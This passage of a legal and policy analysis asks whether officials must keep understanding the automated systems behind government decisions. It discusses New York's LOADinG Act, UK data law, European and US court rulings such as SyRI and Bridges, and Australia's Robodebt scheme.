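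| 21 December 2024 | A condition of use for state agencies | Required of state agencies | State employees |
| 14 February 2025 | Repealed | Repealed | Kept, without the ban on giving future work to software |
| 19 December 2025 | Definition restored, but not the ban on use without review | Restored and extended to local government | Extended to schools and public universities |
| 13 February 2026 | Repealed | Repealed | Extended to counties, cities, towns and villages |

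Anyone who looks up the Act online can easily mistake the repealed rules for current law. The New York State Senate's page *Impact assessments* has carried the full text of the 2024 assessment rule, with a line underneath giving 1 July 2025 as the date it both took effect and was repealed. PolicyRisk's *New York S 7599*, a bill tracker's page on the December 2025 law, has a timeline that ends with the governor's signature. Both repeals came in separate bills with different numbers, so a reader who follows only the original bill will miss them.

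The remaining provisions are mostly about employment, and none requires anyone to understand a system that decides benefits. State agencies must publish a yearly list of the software they use to make decisions about hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal, and local bodies must do so "to the extent feasible". The state's technology office must keep a public inventory of AI systems that affect people's safety, welfare or rights. The inventory excludes simple rule-based software, so it could omit a program like Robodebt. Agencies may not use AI to displace employees or take over their current duties, but the main protection, in the civil service law, expires on 1 July 2028.

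### Who objected, and to what

The public record contains little about why the legislature dropped the review rule, so the two repeals don't prove that it was too expensive. In New York, the governor and legislative leaders often agree privately to change a bill before she signs it, and the changes then pass as a separate law. According to a paraphrase of the sponsor's memorandum in *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical history by the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, the February 2025 amendment was meant to streamline the accountability and transparency rules and address concerns that some provisions were unnecessarily burdensome.

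The sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, had also sponsored the original Act and later sponsored the bill that restored part of it, so her memorandum may describe the terms of a compromise more than her own opinion. The paraphrase of her memorandum gives no figure for the burden.

The Manhattan Institute mainly objects to the job protections. The law bars an agency from transferring an employee's existing duties to an AI system, even if nobody loses a job, hours or pay. The institute argues that this rules out most of the benefit of AI in government, which comes from moving routine work such as intake and drafting to machines. It also expects agencies to be overcautious, because the law does not define "displacement" and a manager who guesses wrong faces a union complaint, while the gains from a successful system go to the public.

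This is a serious argument against job protections, but not against requiring staff to keep understanding automated decisions. A legislature could let an agency automate all its filing and still require the remaining staff to know where the software fails, or it could forbid any transfer of duties without requiring anyone to understand anything. The institute does not argue that human review or assessments are too burdensome, and it complains that New York has ended up with weak rules on accountability and strict ones on employment. It has found no reported disputes under the law so far, so the burden of the job protections is still a prediction.

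The unions defended both parts. NYSUT (2025), the state's teachers' union, argued that agencies often use AI without oversight or the knowledge of the people affected, and that human judgment should come first in decisions that could change someone's life. The union also said that the February 2025 amendment required human review, but the amendment removed that requirement. Lyons (2025), writing to the governor for the 54,000 state workers in the Public Employees Federation, called for periodic reviews of AI systems because some had already made significant errors. He argued that the risk of discrimination is greater when the public doesn't know which programs the state uses. He also praised the bill's job protections.

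The unions could still be right about oversight even though they have an interest in keeping work for their members. The two aims can support each other, since an agency that dismisses its experienced caseworkers also loses the people most likely to recognise a strange result. They can also conflict. If a review rule serves mainly to preserve jobs, an agency may end up paying people to click "approve" on decisions they don't understand.

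New York's experience therefore doesn't measure the burden of a review rule or what the rule prevents. To weigh the two, a state would have to keep such a rule in force for a few years, record the hours spent on it and the errors found, and then compare the result with the damage from failures like Robodebt.

### The British alternative

The United Kingdom has loosened its rules but kept a role for human review. Its data protection law used to prohibit significant decisions based solely on automated processing, except under specific conditions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that prohibition with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make such decisions more freely if they give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits still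 apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health data.

Under the new system, officials do much of their work after the decision, which can take far less staff time. If people contest 3% of the 100,000 decisions an agency makes in a year, and each case takes an official half an hour, the reviews take 1,500 hours. Spending six minutes on every file would take 10,000 hours. Officials also have longer to think about each case they review.

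The drawback of this saving is that the agency hears only about errors that someone notices and has the energy to contest. People who are overpaid are unlikely to complain until the agency asks for the money back. An agency could look for these errors itself by checking a random sample of decisions, but the four safeguards don't require it to. British officials still have the common-law duty from the *Tameside* case to make reasonable inquiries, though courts enforce it lightly.

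These safeguards still do not apply once an official is meaningfully involved, and the Act does not define meaningful involvement in detail. The parallel provisions for law enforcement, under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) in the Data Protection Act, require anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. A police decision that closely follows a risk score is therefore harder to present as a human decision.

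The regulator has tried to make the standard more definite in draft guidance, the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, published on 31 March 2026. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, a law firm's commentary, reports that under the draft, as before, a decision escapes the rules only if a person takes an active part in it, and a token role does not count. Having a person somewhere in the process isn't enough, since, as Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* notes, many decisions that people regard as automated involve a human at some stage. According to Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, the draft also defines "decision" broadly, which makes it harder for an organisation to argue that its software decides nothing.

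The ICO has reason to distrust what organisations say about their own oversight. In a government survey it cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 2% reported no oversight. But Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that when the ICO looked at recruitment, it found that many employers described their tools as decision support when there was often no meaningful human involvement. That finding covers employers rather than public bodies, but a government agency has the same incentive to describe its software as decision support.

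Public opinion is another reason not to judge these duties only by the hours they take. The ICO cites a survey in which 91% of British adults had concerns about computers making important decisions about them without human input. An agency that saves a few minutes per case may lose that time to complaints and appeals if people don't trust the result. Nobody has shown that this happens, and the survey question was too general to measure how much delay people would accept in return for a human check.

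Britain has no statute specifically on algorithms in public administration. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced a private member's bill in 2024 that would have required public authorities to assess the impact of automated decision systems and meet transparency standards. It had not become law when Parliament passed the 2025 Act. Central government departments must publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, and by November 2025 their register listed more than 100 systems. This duty to publish doesn't require officials to understand the tools they use.

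The guidance on human involvement is not final either. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the Commission's report on online advertising, still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. The Commission also plans a statutory code of practice that will draw on the guidance. Until the Commission finishes, an agency deciding how much time to give its reviewers has to work from a draft that may change and an older version that predates the new law.

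## Do human and civil rights require continuing understanding?

The cost of these duties would matter less if people had a right to them, because an agency can't ignore a right just to save staff time. The argument that people do have such a right runs in four steps:

1. A person has a right to the reasons for an official decision against them, and to a remedy if the decision is wrong.
2. The agency must therefore be able to give reasons that are true.
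3. Someone in the agency must therefore understand the system.
4. Because the system changes, that understanding must be renewed.

European courts have largely accepted the first two steps, at least for some kinds of decision. The third is mostly an inference by scholars and advisers, although the French Conseil constitutionnel came close to adopting it in 2018 when it required agencies to master their algorithms. The fourth has some independent support, because several courts have told authorities to keep checking a system whether or not anyone asks for reasons.

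### Rights to reasons and a remedy in Europe

Two documents contain most of the relevant European rights. The European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and EU member states when they apply EU law.

| Right | Where it is found | What it offers someone facing an automated decision |
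| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | Convention, Article 8; Charter, Articles 7 and 8 | The state may analyse their data only on a legal basis and in proportion to its aim |
| Fair hearing | Convention, Article 6; Charter, Article 47 | An independent court, and a fair chance to answer the case against them |
| Effective remedy | Convention, Article 13; Charter, Article 47 | A body that can examine their complaint and correct the wrong |
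| Equality | Convention, Article 14; Charter, Article 21 | No unjustified difference in treatment on grounds such as sex or ethnic origin |
| Good administration | Charter, Article 41 | A chance to be heard, access to their file, and reasons for the decision |

Only the last of these expressly requires reasons. Article 41 is addressed to EU institutions, but the EU's courts treat it as reflecting a general principle that national authorities must also follow when they apply EU law. The other rights indirectly call for reasons, since a person who doesn't know why an agency refused her can hardly argue that it was wrong. Article 6 of the Convention covers disputes about many welfare benefits but not decisions on asylum or immigration, so an asylum seeker has to rely on other provisions.

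The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, connected these rights to self-learning systems in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). An EU directive requires airlines to give passenger records to a special unit in each country. The unit compares the records with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. An official must review each match individually before the unit passes it on. A Belgian human rights group argued that the scheme violated the right to privacy.

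The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the court held that this rules out a self-learning system that can change its criteria, or their weights, without human intervention or review. It added that because such systems are opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. That could make the official's review pointless and deprive the passenger of the right to an effective remedy, especially if she wanted to show that the result was discriminatory.

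The court also held that the authorities must ensure that the passenger can understand how the criteria and programs work, so that she can decide whether to sue, although they need not show her the criteria at first. If she sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs operate, and so must she, unless state security is at stake.

This strongly supports the first step, but it is weaker support for a general rule against opaque systems. The exclusion depends on the wording of a directive about air passengers, and the court said only that opacity "may" deprive people of a remedy. A benefits agency whose law does not mention pre-determined criteria could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply to it, but it would still have to show that claimants could challenge its decisions effectively.

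### The reasons have to be true

An Austrian woman, whom the court called CK, tried to get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator refused because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good. The Austrian court hearing her case saw clear signs that this information contradicted the profile on which the operator had acted.

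In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the European Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. If the company's real profile differed from the one it had shown her, it had to explain the difference. The company had to give an explanation even if the calculation was complex, and a mathematical formula would not be enough, because few people could use it to challenge the result.

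This case concerned a private company, but the same provision of the GDPR applies to government agencies, and it comes close to the second step of the argument. An agency that sends a clear but false explanation has not complied. However, the right covers only decisions that software makes alone. The court had already extended that category in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's note, explains that a score now counts as an automated decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it. A fraud score might therefore count if officials nearly always follow it, but would not if they treat it as a minor clue. Legislatures can also restrict the right for certain public purposes, if the restriction is proportionate.

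Someone must be able to check whether an explanation is true. The Austrian court's appointed expert wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it had given CK on each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With that list, CK could have seen whether people with similar data got similar scores. The European court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This did not give CK a right to everything the expert wanted disclosed, but Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets generally override the right of access.

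CK's case also shows how slow a remedy can be. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019, and the decision became final. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing new. More than five years later, she was still in court over what the explanation should contain.

The Hague District Court (2020) heard a case in which the Dutch government refused to let anyone check its account of SyRI, a system that linked data from several public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. SyRI could use 17 categories of data, and the court remarked that it was hard to think of any personal data the system could not process. SyRI assigned points for each risk indicator and produced a possible match when the total passed a threshold. After a further check, a person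 could be listed in a register of risk reports for two years without being told.

The government said that SyRI was a simple decision tree and did not learn. It refused to disclose the indicators or the model, saying that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection, so the court could not establish whether the description was right. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to interfere with privacy and did not require the government to prove in advance that SyRI worked. But it found that the legislation was too hard to verify and had too few safeguards, and so violated Article 8 of the Convention.

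According to *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, the SyRI ruling was one of the first times a court used Article 8 to stop an automated system run by welfare authorities. The problem was that nobody outside the ministry could check what its analysts said about SyRI. The court did not find that officials lacked an understanding of the system, and the analysts may have known exactly how it worked. The court left open whether other legal safeguards might make up for the secrecy. It also chose not to decide whether SyRI violated the rights to a fair hearing and an effective remedy, so the case settles less about remedies than writers sometimes suggest.

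### Due process in the United States

American law has no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. People rely mainly on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which applies when the government takes away something the law entitles them to, such as a benefit they already receive. Being selected for investigation is not enough, so the 800 people on the invented agency's fraud list would have no claim until the agency stopped or reduced a payment.

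Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts decide how much process is due by weighing three factors:

- how much the person stands to lose;
- how likely the current procedure is to take it away wrongly, and how far another safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Suppose a state uses a formula to set home-care budgets for 4,000 disabled people, and the formula sets 400 of the budgets $700 a month too low. The first factor clearly favours the claimants, because someone who loses that much care may have to move into an institution.

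The second and third factors depend on the safeguard. If the state's letters give only the new amount, perhaps 80 of the 400 will get the mistake corrected on appeal. If the letters also list the facts the formula used and the points it gave for each, perhaps 240 will. The better letter would save 160 people a combined loss of about $1.3 million a year. If it costs the state $20,000, a court should have little difficulty ordering it.

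That still leaves 160 people with budgets that are too low. Their facts may all be correct and the fault may lie in the formula, but they can't discover that from a letter. An annual test that found the fault would save them another $1.3 million, so it would be worth ordering even if it cost $100,000. Training officials is harder to justify on these figures. If trained officials would find only 10 of the 160 mistakes, worth $84,000 a year, and the training cost $200,000, the state could reasonably object. Due process therefore values officials' understanding only for the mistakes it prevents, and a claimant has to show that it would prevent enough of them.

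One court case concerned secret scores that could lead to Houston teachers losing their jobs. The software company SAS calculated them with a statistical model that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The school district did not check the scores. Even the teachers' expert, who had more access than any teacher could get, failed to reproduce them. The district also admitted that correcting one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores, so it would not simply fix a mistake when someone found one.

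The federal court let the due process claim go forward in 2017 because the teachers had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. It rejected their separate claim that the model was too inaccurate to use. Under the lenient standard for such claims, a government may use an imprecise tool if it has some rational basis for doing so. The court thus tolerated a poor formula more readily than one that nobody could check. The district settled later that year, before the case reached a jury, and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

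The court did not require the district's managers to understand the model. It suggested that if basing serious decisions on a secret algorithm makes a fair procedure impossible, the remedy is for the agency to drop the policy and let the company keep its algorithm secret. The district could also have met the objection by giving the teachers' expert enough access to recalculate the scores, which would not have improved its managers' own understanding.

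*K.W. v. Armstrong* concerned a formula that Idaho's health department used to calculate home-care budgets for people with developmental disabilities. Many budgets fell sharply in 2011, and the letters announcing the cuts didn't explain why. The department at first treated the formula as a trade secret. When the claimants' lawyers obtained it, they found that the department had built it from old records after discarding about two thirds of them because of errors and implausible entries.

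In 2016 a federal judge found a due process violation because the formula produced arbitrary results and the appeals process could not reliably correct them. He ordered the department to improve the formula and test it regularly. The parties settled in early 2017, and the department agreed to develop a new method.

The Idaho formula was a spreadsheet, and anyone in the department could have opened it and read the weights. The main problem was that the department did not know how the formula performed, in particular that it set many people's budgets too low. The case is the best American authority for a duty to understand a system's errors, but the judge required testing and did not say who had to understand the results.

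### Equality law and the duty to find out

The right to reasons only helps people who suspect that something is wrong. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, points out that discrimination by software is hard to suspect. If a system refuses women twice as often as men, a woman it refuses cannot tell, because she sees only her own decision. The study describes a British medical school that in the 1980s trained a program on its past admissions. The program learned to disadvantage women and people from immigrant backgrounds because the earlier selectors had done so, and an individual rejection letter would not have revealed this.

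English law deals with the problem through the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination whenever they carry out their functions. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal applied this duty to South Wales Police, who had been using live face recognition to compare faces in crowds with a watch list. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, argued that the force had not properly considered whether the software was less accurate for women and people from ethnic minorities.

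The police replied that there was no evidence of bias in their software, and that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. The supplier had refused, for commercial reasons, to reveal details of the software's training data. The court found this understandable but said it did not help the police, because the duty belongs to the public authority, which cannot delegate it to a contractor. The force had never tried to check, directly or through independent verification, whether the software had an unacceptable bias.

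The officer's check did not solve the problem either. People also make mistakes when they compare faces. More importantly, the equality duty concerns the steps an authority takes to inform itself, and an officer who looks at one match at a time learns nothing about error rates across groups. The police lost this part of the case because they did not know whether the software was biased, and the judges did not find that it was.

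The duty continues because it applies to each use of a power as well as to the decision to buy a tool. A force that scans a crowd every month is exercising its functions each time. If the supplier updates the software, or the force changes how it uses it, the force's earlier findings may no longer apply. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested facial recognition software for British police forces. It found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups when the software was set to require a close match. With a looser setting, the software wrongly matched Black people more often than people from other ethnic groups. An officer who loosened the setting to get more matches could therefore no longer rely on the first result, and probably would not realise this unless somebody had explained it.

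*Bridges* gives better support for continuing knowledge of a system than most cases about explanations, because nobody has to complain first. But "due regard" requires a proper process, not a particular result, the court asked only for reasonable steps, and an outside laboratory can do the testing. The duty also covers only protected characteristics such as race, sex and disability. If the invented agency's score is unreliable for seasonal workers, equality law will not require the agency to find out, unless those workers belong disproportionately to a protected group. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes this as a general gap, because software can sort people into new categories that no statute mentions.

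EU law can be stricter. In the passenger data case, the court held that the ban on discriminatory criteria covers indirect as well as direct discrimination, so neutrally worded criteria are unlawful if they put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. A unit can't comply just by reading its criteria, because the disadvantage shows up only in the results.

American law has moved in the opposite direction. Under a disparate-impact rule, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms one group much more than others without an adequate justification. Such rules give an agency a reason to measure its results. The Constitution contains no such rule, because the Supreme Court has held since 1976 that its guarantee of equal protection forbids only intentional discrimination. For state benefits agencies, the main rule came from regulations under Title VI of the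 Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination on grounds of race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Supreme Court decided in 2001 that only the federal government, not private individuals, could enforce those regulations.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to begin repealing the related regulations. The Justice Department removed the disparate-impact provisions from its own Title VI regulations in December 2025. This did not repeal other departments' separate Title VI regulations for the programmes they fund. An executive order also can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it in housing law in 2015. States may have their own rules.

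The change gives agencies less reason to check whether their systems' error rates differ by race. Suppose an agency's fraud model wrongly flags 4% of white claimants and 9% of Black claimants. Under a disparate-impact rule, the agency risks losing federal money if it cannot justify the difference, and failing to calculate the figures does not help its case. If only intentional discrimination counts, an agency that never calculates them can more easily defend itself by saying it didn't know. An American claimant could not use the reasoning in *Bridges* against that agency.

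Secrecy makes this worse. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the American law professor Sonia Katyal argues that intellectual property law obstructs civil rights law, because companies can use it to shield their algorithms from scrutiny and courts too often let them. She expects little from legislators, so she proposes remedies inside companies, including codes of conduct and protection for whistleblowers. These could reveal some problems that outsiders cannot see. But whistleblowers can only report what someone inside has noticed, so protecting them also depends on employees who understand the system to be effective.

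### Can an agency give true reasons without understanding its system?

The main objection to the third step is that a system can produce reasons without anyone understanding how it works. A program that applies fixed rules can correctly print "your savings are above the limit" on every refusal, long after everyone who wrote it has retired. The claimant gets a true reason that she can dispute, and no official has to know how the code works.

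The objection also holds for some learned models. The European Court of Justice suggested in CK's case that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. Software can work this out by trial and error. Suppose the invented agency flags anyone who scores 65 or more, and a claimant scores 71. The software reruns the model, changing one fact at a time, and finds that she would have scored 62 if her form had arrived on time. The agency can then truthfully write to her that it would not have flagged her if she had sent the form earlier, without anyone there knowing why a late form raises the score.

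Supporters of the four-step argument reply that such reasons may be false. CK was told about equal weighting and a good score, but the operator had acted on something else. The risk is greater if a language model writes the letter, because it can produce a fluent reason that had nothing to do with the decision, and researchers have found that such models explain their own answers unreliably. An official who doesn't understand the system can't tell a true letter from a false one. Even the trial-and-error method gives a false answer if someone runs it on a newer version of the model than the one that made the decision.

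A true reason can also mislead. Suppose the software calculates that the same claimant would also have scored 63 if she had lived in a different district. Both explanations are true, but the agency can tell her only about the late form. She would then never learn that her address counted against her, which might have been the basis of a discrimination claim. To choose honestly between the explanations, somebody has to know that both exist and why the address matters.

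The reply is good, but it does not fully establish the third step. It shows only that someone must be able to check whether the agency's reasons are true and complete. That person needs records of the system version and data used for each decision, and enough skill to test the system. This could be an outside auditor, an employee of the supplier or a court-appointed expert. The right to true reasons does not require the caseworker to understand the system. An agency with no such person on its own staff would risk learning that its letters were false only when someone sued, but taking that risk would not by itself breach the right.

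Officials can also give true reasons without mentioning the software. If an official reconsiders the file and reaches her own decision, the reasons she gives can be her actual reasons. She can tell a claimant that two payslips are missing without mentioning the score that led her to review the file. The explanation is false only if she would have approved the claim had there been no score, or if she followed the score and looked for a justification afterwards. Officials may not always know whether they made their own decision or relied on the score.

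The clearest statement of the third step comes from the Dutch Council of State's Advisory Division, which comments on proposed legislation. It wrote that the user of a self-learning system does not understand why the system finds a link between data, and concluded that an authority relying even partly on such a system cannot properly justify its decisions. The Hague court quoted this passage in the SyRI case and agreed with the Division that the legislation left room for self-learning systems. But the court accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time and decided the case on privacy and transparency, so the passage is not a holding of the court.

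Calo and Citron also infer a need for understanding, from Congress's reasons for giving agencies power, and Huq infers one from the English duty to make reasonable inquiries. Both inferences are plausible, but no court has yet relied on either to decide a case about officials who did not understand their software. In its 2023 judgment on police data analysis, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court was willing to let special safeguards compensate for systems whose workings people can trace only to a limited extent.

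The passenger data ruling requires more than the other rulings do of the officials who handle individual cases. The court said that each unit must give its reviewers clear, objective criteria for checking whether a match really concerns someone who may be involved in serious crime, and whether the automated processing was non-discriminatory. Reviewers can't check for discrimination without knowing something about how the system behaves across cases. The ruling comes close to requiring that officials be able to find errors, which is one part of continuing understanding.

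The court had a practical reason to care, because according to figures it considered, reviewers had found that at least five of every six people the automated matching flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The reviewers evidently didn't approve everything the software produced, but that doesn't show they understood it, since a reviewer can often clear a passenger by checking a birth date.

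### Does the law require understanding to be renewed?

The fourth step is hard to deny if someone has to understand a system, because a true explanation has to describe the version that made the decision. But the third step is uncertain, so rulings that directly require continuing checks are more useful evidence.

The directive on passenger data requires units to review their criteria regularly. The European Court of Justice interpreted this to mean that units must update the criteria when circumstances change and use their experience to keep false matches as low as possible. For example, if reviewers keep clearing passengers who booked a one-way flight with cash, the unit has to notice the pattern and reconsider the criterion. It can do so only if the people who run the system hear from the people who review the matches. The court also required units to keep records of the processing and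 the individual reviews, so that they and others can check whether the processing is lawful.

The equality duty in *Bridges* continues for as long as an authority uses a tool, and the Idaho judge ordered regular testing of the budget formula. All three rulings concern knowledge of the system, not just of the individual case. None of them sets an interval or requires anyone to test what officials know. An authority could probably comply with all three by hiring a competent contractor to test the system every year and acting on the report. A court would probably not find a breach solely because the officials who use the system never read the report and so learned nothing from it.

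The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, would turn some of these principles into general obligations. Four of its articles are relevant:

- Article 8 requires adequate transparency and oversight, suited to the context and the risks.
- Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies. States must ensure that information about systems that can significantly affect human rights is documented, and that affected people get enough of it to contest a decision that AI made or substantially informed.
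- Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects someone's human rights.
- Article 16 requires states to have measures for identifying, preventing and reducing risks. These must apply repeatedly throughout a system's life, include monitoring and documentation, and where appropriate involve testing before first use and after significant changes.

Article 14 improves on the GDPR in one way, because it also covers decisions that AI only "substantially informed". An agency could not escape it by having an official sign the refusal. Of the treaty's provisions, Article 16 comes closest to the fourth step. It requires a state to ensure that someone monitors a system and checks it again after an important change. It does not require officials to understand what the checks reveal, so a state could comply by setting up a central testing office that never speaks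 to caseworkers.

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, according to an announcement by the Council of Europe (2026). The EU is not a member state of the Council, so the treaty still needs four more ratifications, including at least three from member states. Until then, a claimant in the United Kingdom or the United States cannot rely on Article 14 in court. Even after the treaty takes effect, each government will choose its own measures, so the effect on a benefits office will depend on the law that the national parliament passes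 to carry it out.

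## Would better understanding have prevented past failures?

Courts have mostly not required officials to understand their software, so the case for such a duty depends largely on the harm it would prevent. Three failures are documented well enough to judge this: Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Michigan's unemployment fraud system. In each, a government wrongly demanded money from thousands of people for years. Checking that the people in charge understood the system could have helped if they didn't know what was going wrong, but much less if they knew and carried on, or if the law itself produced the harsh result.

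### Robodebt

Australian law bases a person's income support on what they earned each fortnight. The tax office's records showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt compared those records with the earnings recipients had reported. If a recipient didn't explain a discrepancy, or confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights.

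Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and draws benefit for the other 13. Her benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 that fortnight. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefit, so she owes nothing. But her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. It would then calculate that the government had overpaid her by A$450 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, or A$5,850 in total. The scheme could add a 10% penalty of A$585.

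According to the Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt, whose overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officials had sometimes averaged income before the scheme began, often when the recipient agreed that the result was right. They had reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand and asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, officials planned 866,857 reviews and left recipients to disprove the debt with payslips up to five years old, though the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

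Some officials understood the problem before the scheme began. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, devised the scheme. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015, ministers were briefed that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March, officials had drafted a Cabinet paper that did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. Cabinet's expenditure committee approved the plan on 25 March.

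The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains part of this reversal. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services, who knew social security law, by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging. It also blamed a rushed timetable and the "profound ignorance" of that law in the branch that developed the scheme.

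The best argument that continuing understanding would have helped comes from the 2015 pilots. If Social Services had been obliged to examine the software then, its staff would have seen that the software averaged income. The anti-corruption investigators criticised Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, for not monitoring whether Human Services kept its promise.

Later events suggest that finding out would not have been enough. By January 2017, newspapers were widely reporting false debts. According to its own figures, Human Services had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. Instead, Social Services obtained a new opinion from an in-house lawyer that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. Wilson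 then misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, and the anti-corruption body found that this too was corrupt conduct.

The Ombudsman examined the software's rules and reported in April 2017 that they matched the law. This outside check had passed an unlawful system, and ministers cited the report as proof that the critics were wrong. Outsiders depend on what an agency chooses to show them, as the Hague court found with SyRI. In this case, the Ombudsman had received a false explanation of the earlier legal advice.

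Other warnings did not stop the averaging. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set aside debts because averaging could not prove them. Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging other people's income. In August 2018 an outside law firm told Social Services in a draft opinion that the method was not permissible, but the department did not act on the advice. The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts only in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, had rejected the method and two recipients had gone to court.

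It is harder to say how many ministers and senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful. Justice Murphy of the Federal Court wrote in 2021 that the flaw should have been obvious to them, but he saw little evidence that they knew. The National Anti-Corruption Commission had more evidence, yet cleared four of the six people it investigated. One of the four was Scott Morrison, the minister who took the plan to Cabinet, relying on his department's assurance that no legislation was needed. Robodebt was therefore partly a failure of understanding among ministers, caused by their own officials.

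The Australian government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, issued with the inquiry's report, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

The scheme also had more ordinary faults. The software sometimes deleted earnings that people had declared, or counted one job twice because the employer's name appeared differently in two records. Human Services launched the full online version in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot. Competent testing and better-trained staff would probably have caught these errors, but correcting them all would have left averaging in place.

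The Royal Commission called the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. That was true where automation replaced officers who looked for payslips. But in 2015 Human Services also ran a manual version of Robodebt, in which staff relied on the same employer totals when people didn't reply. Officials who have to apply a bad rule work more slowly than the software but produce the same false debts.

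### What Australia has changed since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework under which people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain their automation in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use.

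Neither would require an agency to show that its officials understand a system. The list of things to audit also omits lawfulness, although Robodebt's main defect was that it was unlawful. The inquiry addressed lawfulness in separate recommendations on Cabinet papers, which must now state whether a proposal needs legislation and include any legal advice on the point. It also recommended that front-line workers have better ways to tell managers about problems, and that senior officials spend some time doing front-line work.

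The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. By February 2026 it had implemented the recommendations about legal advice in Cabinet papers but had not finished the framework for automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* (2024) found 46 instances of federal legislation that authorised automated decisions, only some of them with safeguards. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

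Two narrower rules are further along. The OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for officials who commission legislation, states that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under an Act. If drafters had followed this in 2015, someone would have had to describe the software to Parliament. A 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act also requires agencies and companies to disclose automated decision-making in their privacy policies. This requirement starts on 10 December 2026, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* (2026). Under it, people would have learned that Human Services used software, but not necessarily that the software divided their annual earnings by 26.

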